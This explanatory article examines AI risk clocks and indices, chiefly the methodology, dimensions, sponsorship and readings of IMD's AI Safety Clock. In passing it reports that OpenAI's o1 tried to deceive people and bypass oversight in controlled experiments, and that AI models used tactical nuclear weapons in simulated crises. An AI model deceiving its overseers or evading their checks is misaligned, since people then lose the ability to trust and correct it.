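# Clocks and indices that show the public how dangerous AI is

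## What are AI risk clocks and indices, and where do they come from?

AI risk clocks and indices are public indicators that reduce a judgement about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) to a form readers can take in at a glance, such as a clock face, a percentage, a score or a letter grade. The best known is the AI Safety Clock of IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland. IMD (2024) launched it in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. On 16 March 2026, IMD (2026) announced that it had moved the clock two minutes, to 23:42. This setting, 18 minutes to midnight, is still the latest assessment on the school's page, *AI Safety Clock*.

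Such a clock's reading changes only when its makers decide to move it, either forward or back. Midnight stands for whatever event the makers treat as catastrophe. IMD describes it as the point when uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (UAGI) could inflict significant harm on humanity. UAGI is the school's term for highly capable AI that acts outside human control and could do serious harm. Because IMD's definition requires only that UAGI could inflict this harm, its clock could in principle reach midnight without anyone being hurt.

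### The Doomsday Clock

IMD acknowledges that it took the format from the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a publication that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in Chicago in 1945, put the original on its cover in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the hands at seven minutes to midnight, the starting point for all later settings, because “it suited my eye,” as the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* quotes her.

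Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, moved the Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight to three after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and he decided every further move until his death in 1973. A board then took over. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* describes the current Science and Security Board as 18 experts who meet twice a year, consult colleagues and the Bulletin's sponsors, who include several Nobel laureates, and announce the setting in late January. The board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. It has no formula, and Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus, in *The Doomsday Clock*, that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time.

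The meaning of midnight has also changed. In 1947 it meant nuclear war. In 2007 the board added climate change and dangerous developments in the life sciences and other new technologies. Bronson has conceded that climate change, unlike a nuclear exchange, has no clear before and after midnight.

The hand was farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, as the Cold War was ending. It stood at two minutes in 1953 and again in 2018, and since 2020 the board has given its settings in seconds. On 27 January 2026 it chose 85 seconds, the closest yet. The setting was unchanged in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* issue, and Talker News expects the next announcement in January (*Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?*, 2026).

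AI is one of many dangers considered in the 2026 setting. The accompanying statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), covers nuclear weapons, climate change and biology before turning to AI as a separate subject. The board worries that AI could help someone design pathogens that people have no defence against, that the United States, Russia and China are building it into their armed forces, and that it will flood public debate with false information. It also criticises the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. A longer companion text, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), adds that relying too heavily on opaque decision-support software in nuclear command could be dangerous even if a human always makes the final decision. Neither text discusses AI that escapes human control, which is the sole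 subject of IMD's clock. The board mostly treats AI as something that makes older dangers worse, and it does not say how much of the latest move, from 89 seconds to 85, is due to AI.

### Five types of indicator

For some clocks, such as IMD's, a team looks at many developments and picks a position on a dial. The minutes on the dial are not a unit of measurement.

A percentage countdown works in a similar way but ends at 100 instead of midnight. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI consultant, publishes a “conservative countdown to AGI”, a percentage for how far he thinks the field has come towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do. A countdown at 90 percent means that its maker thinks the field has made 90 percent of the progress needed. Readers can easily mistake this for a 90 percent chance that AGI will arrive. The figure on its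 own also doesn't show how long the last 10 percent will take.

A composite index combines several measures into one number. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, publishes one based on AI models' results in several safety tests. Anyone with the inputs and the formula can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

Report cards grade companies. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to give AI developers letter grades for their safety practices. The name is a little unfortunate because it suggests a measurement of AI rather than of companies' conduct.

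Incident counts cover past events. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, and anyone can count the entries for a given year.

These indicators measure different things: the state of the world, how close a technology is, how a model behaves, how a company conducts itself, or which accidents have already happened. They can therefore move in opposite directions without contradicting one another. For example, a company might earn a better grade in the same month that its newest model scores worse on a safety test and IMD leaves its clock unchanged.

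Some publishers show several indicators side by side in a dashboard instead of merging them into one number. In a webinar, Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, makes the case for combining them because the human eye cannot see more than three dimensions, so readers faced with a page of twenty charts must combine them unaided. The case against is that combining indicators involves choices that a single number hides.

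### How to build a composite index

Mazziotta lists ten steps in building an index, from developing a theory of what it should measure to drawing the final chart. Four decisions largely determine the result: which measures to use, how to put them on a common scale (normalisation), how much each one counts (its weight), and what formula combines them (the aggregation rule).

Suppose somebody wants a danger score for an AI model and chooses three measures. The raw figures below are invented.

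| Measure | This model | Lowest and highest among all models | Score, 0 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking tasks solved | 90% | 20% to 90% | 10.0 |
| Longest task finished without help | 43 hours | 0 to 50 hours | 8.6 |
| Harmful requests carried out | 7% | 0% to 50% | 1.4 |

Hours can't be added to percentages, so the last column puts all three measures on one scale. It uses min-max, the common method in the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards*, which subtracts the lowest value from the model's value and divides the result by the distance between the lowest and highest values. For the hours, that gives 43 ÷ 50 = 0.86, or 8.6 on a scale of ten. High figures must also mean the same thing on every measure. Here a higher figure always means more danger, so the builder would have had to reverse the third measure if it had been “harmful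 requests refused”.

Under min-max scaling, a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. If a newer model finishes a 100-hour task, the range doubles and the old model's score drops from 8.6 to 4.3. A builder can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, but the measure may then saturate, meaning that models reach the top and it can no longer show change.

The builder then chooses how to weight the three scores. With equal weights, they average 6.7. If hacking counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the result is 7.5. If harmful requests count for half instead, it is 5.4. The model and the tests are the same in all three cases. The results differ only because the builder's opinion about what matters has changed, and there may be no fact that settles which opinion is right.

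The aggregation rule can matter even more. The three scores in the table come from a teaching example in *Step 6 Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), part of a course on building indices at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their arithmetic mean (add the scores, divide by three) is 6.7, while their geometric mean (multiply them, take the cube root) is 4.9. *Step 6* explains that a high score can fully offset a low one in the arithmetic mean, but only partly in the geometric mean.

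If the second score rises by a point, to 9.6, and the third falls by a point, to 0.4, then according to the table the model can work alone for 48 hours but carries out only 2 percent of harmful requests. The arithmetic mean stays at 6.7, but the geometric mean drops by nearly a third, from 4.9 to 3.4.

The right way to combine the scores depends on how one thinks the harm comes about. If a model can do damage only when it has skill, persistence and willingness together, multiplying makes sense, because a near-zero score on any of them should make the total low. IMD leans toward this view, writing that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans. If each property is dangerous by itself, adding is better. Multiplying also means that a single zero makes the whole index zero. Min-max scaling assigns a zero to whichever model is lowest on a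 measure, so a careless builder could give a model that excels at hacking a danger score of zero because it had the best record of refusing requests.

Composite indices can still be useful. If the builder publishes the choices behind an index, a critic can recalculate it with other weights and check whether the ranking of models changes. Mazziotta's list includes a step for this kind of check and another for going back to the underlying data.

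### Order without distance

Caperna warns that both averages need quantitative indicators. Taking an average means assuming that the distance from 2 to 3 equals the distance from 8 to 9. That assumption fails on an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the values. Places in a race, for example, show that the runner-up finished behind the winner, but not whether the gap was a second or an hour. Letter grades are also ordinal, until somebody decides that the step from A to B equals the step from B to C.

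Index builders sometimes deliberately discard the size of the differences between values. One option in the Joint Research Centre's *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023) is to replace each value with its rank. Models that solve 90, 89 and 20 percent of a set of tasks then become first, second and third, and the 1-point gap between the first two looks the same as the 69-point gap between the last two.

The Doomsday Clock seems to be ordinal at best. In an interview republished in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), Bronson said the Bulletin asks its experts to set aside all nuance and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. Their answers indicate only a direction, so the board has to find the number of seconds in some other way. The 1991 setting of 17 minutes is exactly twelve times the 2026 setting of 85 seconds, but nothing in the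 procedure supports the conclusion that the world of 2026 is twelve times as dangerous as the world of 1991.

Likewise, IMD's move from 29 minutes to 18 means that IMD thinks the risk has grown, not that 38 percent of the distance to UAGI is gone. A two-minute move in one year need not represent the same change in risk as a two-minute move in another. Comparing the two clocks is even more misleading because midnight means something different on each, so IMD's 18 minutes and the Bulletin's 85 seconds do not show that AI is the smaller danger.

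### Readings and probabilities

Both makers deny that they are forecasting. The Bulletin said in 2015, in a text that TRANSCEND reposted, that its clock is “not a forecasting tool” and that the board studies existing trends and past events. IMD writes that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI.

A complete forecast includes an event, a date and a probability. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes one from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the odds that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Many well-known predictions lack one of these parts. IMD lists several, including Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 to 30 percent chance of an existential AI catastrophe, which has no date, and Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level intelligence by 2029, which has no probability.

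A forecast that gives a probability and a time period can be converted into a yearly risk, but a clock reading such as 18 minutes to midnight cannot. IMD also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years if there is no strict regulation. Spread evenly, that is about a third of 1 percent a year, while Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year. Hubinger's estimate is therefore roughly three times Hinton's or more, though Hinton's is conditional. An insurer or a government could compare either figure with the yearly risk of some other disaster.

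IMD dismisses most such predictions as speculative opinions based only on subjective assessment, and calls its own approach more rigorous. It has a point about the opinions, since Hubinger's 10 percent is one person's judgement and was not calculated with a formula. Events can't do much to test it either. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be consistent with a forecast of 10 percent, and if it isn't, nobody will be left to check. But forecasters can also answer nearer-term questions, such as whether an AI model will pass a given test by a given month. With many such answers, an observer can check whether the events they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten.

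## What goes into the IMD AI Safety Clock?

IMD publishes a good deal about what the makers of its clock look at but almost nothing about how they turn that into minutes, and anyone who wanted to check the clock would need to know both.

### Uncontrolled AGI

The clock's page has two definitions of UAGI. In the introduction, IMD describes it as autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. A badly designed set of stock-trading programs might already meet this definition, so one could argue that midnight has already passed. IMD gives a much stricter definition further down, in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). There, UAGI has to excel at cognitive tasks, adapt to new situations, carry out complex operations unsupervised in many environments, and act in the physical world, which is far beyond any trading program.

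IMD's descriptions of midnight vary too. At launch, it was the point at which UAGI could inflict significant harm on humanity. A few weeks later, in the October 2024 TIME essay *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, the clock's creator, IMD strategy professor Michael Wade, called it the tipping point at which uncontrolled AGI could bring about existential risks. IMD (2025) then described it as the moment when UAGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests, though UAGI is uncontrolled by definition. The launch press release, reprinted as Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, lists harms that range from disrupted financial markets to AI in control of nuclear weapons, and the clock has a single midnight for all of them.

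### The three dimensions

IMD tracks progress towards UAGI along three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems. Autonomy is how far it can work without human input. Execution is what it can do in the world. IMD limits execution to physical tasks in one FAQ answer, but elsewhere on the page it includes social networks and the manipulation of markets.

The argument for tracking all three dimensions is roughly that each adds to the risk. A sophisticated AI might discover a weakness in the financial markets, but if it only reports the weakness, people decide what happens next. If it is also autonomous, it could exploit the weakness without anyone knowing. Execution then determines how much damage it can do. IMD's example is an AI that runs an energy grid or a transport network and could cause mass casualties. IMD doesn't say whether it multiplies the three dimensions,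 adds them or does neither.

All three dimensions describe what AI is able to do rather than what it tends to do. A capable, autonomous and well-connected system that reliably follows its operators' wishes would look the same on these dimensions as one that works against its operators. When IMD (2024) moved the clock in December 2024, it did mention that OpenAI's o1 model had tried to deceive people and bypass oversight in controlled experiments. But this came up in a passage about better reasoning, and the clock has no separate dimension for such behaviour.

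"Autonomy" also covers two different situations. In September 2025, IMD cited Wells Fargo's company-wide rollout of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) as proof that autonomy in business was now a reality. The bank chose to delegate that work and can presumably stop. The word "uncontrolled" suggests a different problem, an AI that its owners are unable to stop. Allowing AI more autonomy may well make that problem more likely, but IMD mostly assumes this link when it should argue for it.

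### Laws, guidelines and company policies

Regulation can move the hand back after technology has moved it towards midnight. IMD looks at laws and international agreements, such as the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It also looks at official guidelines and AI companies' own safety policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

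IMD counts voluntary guidelines as well as binding rules because, it says, guidelines often become law later. Its example is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that referred directly to guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. IMD says it assesses guidelines differently from binding rules, but it doesn't say how differently.

IMD also doubts that some laws will work in practice. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, and IMD asks which human that would be, and at what point in the process. It makes a similar complaint about the Act's use of computing power as a sign of risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training, and developers can reduce the number they need by calculating with less precise numbers. These are fair points, but they make the scoring harder, because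 somebody has to decide how much a law should count when enforcement is uncertain and companies may find a way around it. IMD has published no scale for that.

One of IMD's own examples suggests that there may not be a scale. In *AI on the brink* (4 November 2024), Wade wrote that the clock moves away from midnight whenever governments introduce meaningful guardrails. He said the veto of the Californian bill had moved it closer and the AI Act had helped push it back. But the same article puts the clock at 29 minutes to midnight, the same as at launch. The two effects can't have cancelled out after the launch, because the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before the clock existed. Either the team keeps a finer score that it doesn't publish, or Wade was speaking figuratively.

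### Websites, news feeds and experts

The clock draws mainly on what IMD calls a proprietary dashboard, which follows over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The team adds its own desk research, expert reports and expert opinions. On the technical side, it focuses on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because IMD considers them the most capable general-purpose systems available. It also looks at AI chips, agents, robots, weapons and critical infrastructure, but pays less attention to narrower systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

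IMD put the number of feeds at 3,470 at the launch in September 2024, and the figure was the same in May 2025 and September 2026. That is suspiciously stable, given how much the AI industry changed in those two years. Electronics Media reported a different figure from the launch press release, which described an analysis of technologies and announcements from over 3,500 companies and governments. Neither number would help anyone judge the clock, because both indicate only how much material comes in, and news feeds deliver articles rather than measurements. The dashboard would be a very different instrument depending on whether it counts articles on a topic, sorts them by importance or simply collects links for someone to read.

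IMD bases its case for using experts on research showing that combined judgements are more accurate than individual ones, especially when people make them independently. When many people guess the number of beans in a jar, for example, the average is often close because the guesses that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. But this depends on the jar containing a definite number of beans, and there is no true number of minutes to midnight for the average to approach. Experts could make each other's view of AI more balanced, but that would not make the clock more accurate.

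IMD also admits in the FAQ that few, if any, true experts on AGI risk exist. In the same answer, it dismisses most predictions about AGI as speculative opinion but says it systematically analyses a collection of them. Some come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. For example, IMD's December 2024 article cited predictions of AGI within a few years by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic.

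### What IMD does not publish

To recompute the reading, an outsider would need several things that are missing from the clock's page and from IMD's announcements of December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026:

- a list of the indicators, meaning the exact quantities that the team tracks
- the weight of each indicator and each dimension
- a score for sophistication, autonomy and execution at each setting
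- the names of the experts who take part in the assessment, and how each of them voted, if they vote
- the rule that turns all of this into minutes

IMD writes in the FAQ that it *aspires* to quantify AGI on the three dimensions, which may be the most accurate description of its progress so far. Elsewhere in the FAQ, it calls quantitative metrics central to the analysis, but it doesn't show any of them alongside the clock's readings.

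The nearest thing to a set of scores is a table that IMD published for the clock's first anniversary. It has a row for each clock setting and a column for each dimension, but the cells contain phrases rather than numbers. Under sophistication, the entry for September 2024 is “Rapid LLM advances”, and the entry a year later is a list of new models. It's hard to tell from these how much sophistication increased. The table also has no column for regulation, which IMD treats as central. Instead, it lists deregulation and companies' retreat from safety under execution, next to weapons. Deregulation is surely relevant to risk, but it isn't an ability to act on the physical world, so the dimensions seem to be headings for sorting news more than separate measurements.

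IMD came a little closer to a rule in March 2026, when it described what might move the clock next. It said another powerful model would probably matter less than certain thresholds. One is the appearance of fully autonomous agents that work continuously across organisations with minimal oversight. Another is AI models that plan strategically over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. IMD is also watching the role of AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure. Readers can look out for these events, but the thresholds have no numbers attached. Two people could easily disagree about whether the agents already at work in a large company meet the description, and IMD doesn't say how many minutes the clock would move if those agents did.

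The page also promotes a white paper, *The AI Shift*, which is the most likely place to find the missing details. IMD describes it as an overview of AI developments from October 2025 to March 2026, covering models, autonomous systems, physical AI, military uses and regulation. The description doesn't mention scores, weights or a rule for setting the clock's hand.

The Doomsday Clock has no formula either, and an expert judgement can be worth hearing without one. But the Bulletin is open that a standing board simply decides the time, whereas IMD uses the language of measurement. IMD's *AI on the brink* asks how the time is “calculated” and answers with a list of factors, but it doesn't describe any operation on them, which a calculation would need.

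### A dial of one hour

The IMD clock runs only from 11 pm to midnight, which is why IMD called a three-minute move in December 2024 a major bump. The one-hour range also explains why Wade, in his TIME essay, could describe 29 minutes to midnight as “about halfway there”. At 23:31 the hand has covered 31 of the 60 minutes, or 52 percent. At the present setting of 23:42 it has covered 42 of them, or 70 percent, whereas the hour hand on an ordinary clock would almost touch twelve.

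The choice of dial makes an enormous difference to how the same minutes look:

| Length of the dial | Covered at 29 minutes to midnight | Covered at 18 minutes to midnight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 52% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 96% | 97.5% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 98.8% |

Since its launch, the clock has moved by 18 percentage points if read on a one-hour dial, but by only 1.5 points on a 12-hour dial, a change that someone looking at the picture might not notice. People who don't know that the dial covers one hour will therefore think things were nearly hopeless from the start and have barely changed.

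"Halfway" also implies a starting point, and IMD hasn't defined what 11 pm represents. It could stand for the invention of the computer, the release of ChatGPT or a world with no AI risk at all. Without that definition, 52 and 70 percent describe only the position of the hand on the drawing, although Wade's phrase suggests that they mean more.

The team could have arrived at 29 minutes in a simpler way. At the launch, Wade described four phases of risk (low, medium, high and critical) and said the world was passing from medium to high, according to InfoKomputer, an Indonesian technology site, and VOI's *Overcome The Dangers Of Autonomous AI*. IMD gives no boundaries for these phases, but if each takes up a quarter of the hour, high risk begins at 23:30, one minute before the launch setting of 23:31. The team could then have set the clock by judging that the world was just entering the high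 phase, without any calculation. The critical phase would begin at 23:45, three minutes from the clock's current setting. This is a guess, though it fits the published reading well.

### “Hard data”

Wade made his strongest claim about the method in the TIME essay, where he wrote that the clock is “based on hard data” and that its reading measures how close the world is to the tipping point. The essay does include facts: AI had beaten people at Go and passed business school exams, and a fake video in 2022 had shown the Ukrainian president calling for surrender. But it has no data series, and its only figure for the risk is the clock's reading of 29 minutes. Some of the examples also have little to do with uncontrolled AI. For instance, the bots that spread divisive messages during the 2016 American election were doing what a Russian organisation wanted.

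In the FAQ, IMD is far more modest. It calls the reading symbolic and says the numbers are meant to highlight trends and start discussions. It writes that “attempting to predict UAGI is like placing a bet on the lottery”, but without knowing whether a ticket exists. A year after the launch, IMD called the clock a “metaphorical risk gauge”.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. A thermometer measures today's temperature without predicting tomorrow's, and the clock might do the same for AI. But the clock is meant to show how close the world is to a tipping point, and nobody can measure that without some view of whether and how the tipping point will come about. There may be no tipping point, in which case the 29 minutes don't measure the distance to anything.

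Wade seems to know this. In *We are at the make-or-break moment on AI regulation* (2024), published in The National less than two weeks after the TIME essay, he acknowledged that researchers have no consensus on how close uncontrolled AI is, and that some think it may never arrive. He argued that this uncertainty is a reason to act. That is a respectable argument for precaution, but it works just as well without a clock, and the uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a reading given to the exact minute.

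### Answers from 2024

The FAQ is IMD's fullest account of its method, but much of it dates from the launch. In September 2026 the top of the page gave the reading as 18 minutes, while the answer about the clock's findings still gave 29. Another answer lists SB 1047 among promising efforts at regulation, although California's governor vetoed it in September 2024 and Wade complained about the veto in TIME the following month. The FAQ also describes AI agents as at an early stage, while the top of the page describes them as in mainstream use in business.

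The answer about company policies praises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety levels and matching precautions, for turning broad ideas into practical guidelines. But in March 2026 IMD reported that Anthropic was replacing this policy with a more flexible roadmap with non-binding commitments, and called the change striking.

The old answer in the FAQ doesn't prove that the team uses old evidence, since web pages are often outdated. But IMD promised at the launch to update its methodology regularly. Either it has done so and the FAQ describes a method the team no longer uses, or the current method dates from when IMD considered o1 a recent model.

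### Who makes the clock, and who paid for it

Somebody removed the name of a sponsor, TONOMUS, from the page between May 2025 and September 2026. In the earlier version, IMD put that name in front of both Wade's professorship and the research centre that Wade directs. The later version lists both without it.

TONOMUS is the digital technology subsidiary of NEOM, the city and region that Saudi Arabia is building. In June 2024, three months before the clock appeared, IMD (2024) announced that TONOMUS had given it a grant for independent research and that the new centre would carry the company's name. IMD didn't give the amount in the announcement, but said that an advisory board with three members from each organisation would oversee the centre. Wade said that the support would let his team work “freely and independently”.

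It is unclear how far TONOMUS was involved in the clock itself. VOI reported that IMD and TONOMUS had launched it together, but IMD credits its own experts. IMD's articles on the clock from 2024 and September 2025 end with a disclaimer that TONOMUS does not necessarily hold or endorse the views in them. The March 2026 article doesn't mention TONOMUS at all. The sponsorship has therefore probably ended, at some point after May 2025, though the missing name is weak evidence.

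*For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks*, an article on the technology site Gizmodo, treated the Saudi money as a reason not to take the clock seriously. The money alone doesn't show that anyone influenced the reading, and it isn't obvious whether TONOMUS would have wanted a more or less alarming one. TONOMUS builds AI into the infrastructure of cities, which is one of the dangers IMD counts under execution. A frightening clock could hurt that business, or it could help by making the technology look powerful.

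IMD has an interest of its own, independent of any sponsor, because it sells AI courses to executives. IMD's *TONOMUS Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation* describes the centre's research as a source for these courses, and the clock's page advertises them. This isn't improper for a business school, but outsiders can't check for bias by recalculating the reading. Trust in the clock therefore depends on trust in the people who set it, and IMD hasn't named all of them.

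## How has the IMD clock moved, and do the stated reasons explain the moves?

IMD has moved its clock four times since the launch, always towards midnight. The table sorts IMD's reasons by the clock's three dimensions, and the last column lists reasons that fit none of them. That column includes chips, although IMD's own summary table lists them under sophistication.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Sophistication | Autonomy | Execution | None of the three |
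| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 29 | AI beats people at Go and passes exams | Self-driving cars, recommendation algorithms | Drones, help with energy use and trading | Slow, fragmented regulation |
| 18 December 2024 | 26 | OpenAI's o1, open-source models | Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Partnerships with the defence industry | Competition in chips, expected US deregulation |
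| 25 February 2025 | 24 | DeepSeek's cheap open-source models | Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity | Military use, in passing | Investment, deregulation, companies' retreat from safety |
| 19 September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, Genie 3 | Company-wide use of agents | Weapons, humanoid robots, infrastructure | US policy that favours speed |
| 16 March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days | Agents in Windows, Google Workspace and GitHub | Pentagon strategy, drones, humanoid robots | Chip deals, job losses, US action against state AI laws |

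IMD appears not to have moved the clock since. Its page still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026, and there was no sign of a further move by early December.

### From 29 minutes to 24

In his TIME essay on the clock's first setting, Wade wrote that AI remained largely under human control and did not yet run energy grids, financial markets or weapons by itself. His examples of limited independence were self-driving cars and the algorithms that recommend videos on YouTube and products on Amazon. These examples might explain why the clock should show some risk, but not why it should show 29 minutes instead of 40.

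IMD gave far more reasons for the December 2024 move. On autonomy, it noted that OpenAI was planning an agent called Operator for online transactions, Anthropic had taught its Claude model to move a cursor, click and type, and Microsoft had put ten agents into its business software. On execution, it noted that OpenAI had started working with the defence company Anduril on anti-drone systems, Anthropic had made Claude available to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta had changed its rules to allow military use of its Llama models. The defence items are the strongest reasons because they were new and connected AI to the kind of system that worries IMD most.

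Other items were older. IMD cited a retired general's appointment to OpenAI's board, which happened in June 2024, before the clock existed. It also cited the reasoning ability of o1, which it had already called “a profound step” in the FAQ that accompanied the 29-minute setting. Of the o1 items, only the reports of deceptive behaviour could have been new. A few items have hardly any connection to uncontrolled AI, such as an 81.4 percent rise in investment in agent start-ups, or a senator's letter asking whether foreign groups seeking to influence US AI policy should register as foreign agents.

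A year after the launch, the IMD professor Amit Joshi told IMD that “the rise of Chinese models” had been one of the reasons for the December move. But IMD's announcement at the time mentioned a Chinese chip, from Huawei, and no Chinese model. Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors the following month, in January 2025. Joshi probably confused two moves, which is easy to do because the reasons for them are so similar.

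IMD gave five factors for the February 2025 move, starting with DeepSeek and the spread of agents. Open-source models affect how well AI can be controlled, because anyone can download them and their makers can't switch off the copies, but IMD stressed how quickly and cheaply DeepSeek had built its models.

The other three factors were massive American and Chinese investment, deregulation, and companies' shift from safety to rapid commercialisation. These are good reasons to expect more dangerous AI in future, but the clock should show how close midnight is now. IMD counts the same danger twice if it moves the hand once for the investment and again for the models that the investment pays for.

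### Four minutes in September 2025

Under sophistication, IMD listed GPT-5 and Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive simulations. Under autonomy, it listed mostly business software, including several products designed to keep agents under control. Nvidia's toolkit monitors agents, ServiceNow's product acts as a “control tower” for fleets of them, and IMD itself called Salesforce's product the gold standard for trust and control. If the danger is AI outside human control, better tools for supervising it should move the clock's hand back, or at least not forward.

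Companies are probably buying these tools because they are using more agents. In that case, the reason for moving the clock would be the growth in the number of agents, and IMD gave no figure for that growth.

The execution list mixes serious and trivial developments. It includes Ukraine's plans for AI-equipped drones and China's display of underwater combat systems at a military parade, but also the opening of a shop for humanoid robots. IMD also said that AI models could now carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, where earlier ones had only given advice on them. This may be the best reason for the whole move, and it is close to IMD's own definition of the danger, so it deserved more than one sentence with no example.

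### Two minutes in March 2026

The March 2026 announcement has the longest list of reasons. IMD first cited flagship models that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had released within 25 days, and then turned to chips. Meta had signed agreements worth over $100 billion with the chipmaker AMD, Nvidia had committed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors, and the White House had approved the export of up to 35,000 chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

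More chips let companies train and run bigger models, so there is an indirect link to UAGI. But IMD didn't estimate how much more capable the extra chips would make any model. It also listed the White House's decision to block sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, which should slow Chinese developers.

The threat to jobs matters a great deal, but the examples IMD cited don't show AI escaping human control. Jack Dorsey's company Block cut more than 4,000 people, 40 percent of its staff, and cited AI efficiencies. At best, this suggests that the company trusts AI with more of its work. Amazon eliminated 14,000 middle-management roles. IMD also quoted a UN report that 4.7 percent of women's jobs worldwide face the highest risk of automation, compared with 2.4 percent of men's.

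IMD's launch press release, as Electronics Media reprinted it, already listed “job replacement” among the developments that push the clock towards midnight. But IMD's definitions of UAGI don't mention jobs, and it hasn't explained how the two are connected.

The military items are much more relevant. IMD reported that AI-enabled navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic remove its safety guardrails for military use, and Amodei had refused. IMD also cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who put leading AI models in charge of simulated nuclear crises and found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Behavior in a game may not carry over to a real war, but Payne's study is one of the few items in any of the announcements about what AI tends to do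 rather than what it can do.

Some of the news was good. The European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's global revenue, and the US standards agency NIST had started work on standards for agents. Without these steps, the hand might have moved three or four minutes. Readers can't tell, because IMD doesn't publish its scoring rule.

### The same news twice

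In both September 2025 and March 2026, IMD wrote that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". In March, it called this the most defining shift of the previous six months. Since a technology can cross that line only once, IMD seems to have moved the hand twice for the same event.

IMD may have counted the repeal of the US executive order on AI safety three times. In December 2024, it expected Trump to dismantle the order. In February 2025, after he had revoked it, IMD gave deregulation as a reason, and in March 2026 it mentioned the revocation again. IMD may have meant the last mention as background, but its announcements don't separate background from new evidence, so nobody outside the team can tell which items moved the clock.

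The stated reasons explain the direction of the moves but not their size. AI was becoming more capable, companies were giving it more to do, and armed forces were buying it. But the clock moved two minutes in March 2026, when the reasons included nuclear simulations and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It had moved the same amount in February 2025, when the announcement listed five factors. Many readers who saw the four announcements without the minutes would guess that the March 2026 one belonged to the four-minute move.

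### The speed of the hand

The dates of the IMD clock's moves show that its pace slowed over the year to September 2025. Yet when IMD moved the clock four minutes that month, it called this the largest single adjustment since the launch and wrote that the year's total of nine minutes highlighted “the accelerating pace of risk escalation”.

| Interval | Days | Minutes moved | Minutes per month | Share of the remaining distance covered per month |
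| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September to December 2024 | 83 | 3 | 1.1 | 3.8% |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 69 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.4% |
| February to September 2025 | 206 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 178 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7% |

The largest move came after the longest gap between moves, nearly seven months. The hand moved five minutes in the clock's first five months and four minutes in the next seven. By March 2026 it was moving at less than a third of its original speed.

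One defense of IMD is that a minute close to midnight might stand for more danger than a minute further away. IMD has never said this, but as a rough test, the last column of the table gives each move relative to the distance that was left. The hand also slows down on that measure.

Rounding also makes these speeds uncertain. IMD gives only whole minutes, so if the team keeps a finer score, a two-minute move could represent anything from one minute to three. The speed of the last interval would then be between 0.2 and 0.5 minutes a month, and the speed of the first between 0.7 and 1.5. Neighbouring intervals may not differ in speed, but the first and last do. The launch date is also uncertain. The table uses 26 September 2024, the date in the file name of IMD's launch banner. An earlier date in September would lower the first speed, but to no less than 0.8.

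Finally, IMD drew conclusions about acceleration from the number of minutes, so it can't use the best defence, which is that the minutes have no fixed size and their speed therefore means nothing.

The hand moved 11 minutes in the 536 days between the launch and 16 March 2026, or about one minute every 49 days. If that rate continued, it would cover the remaining 18 minutes by August 2028.

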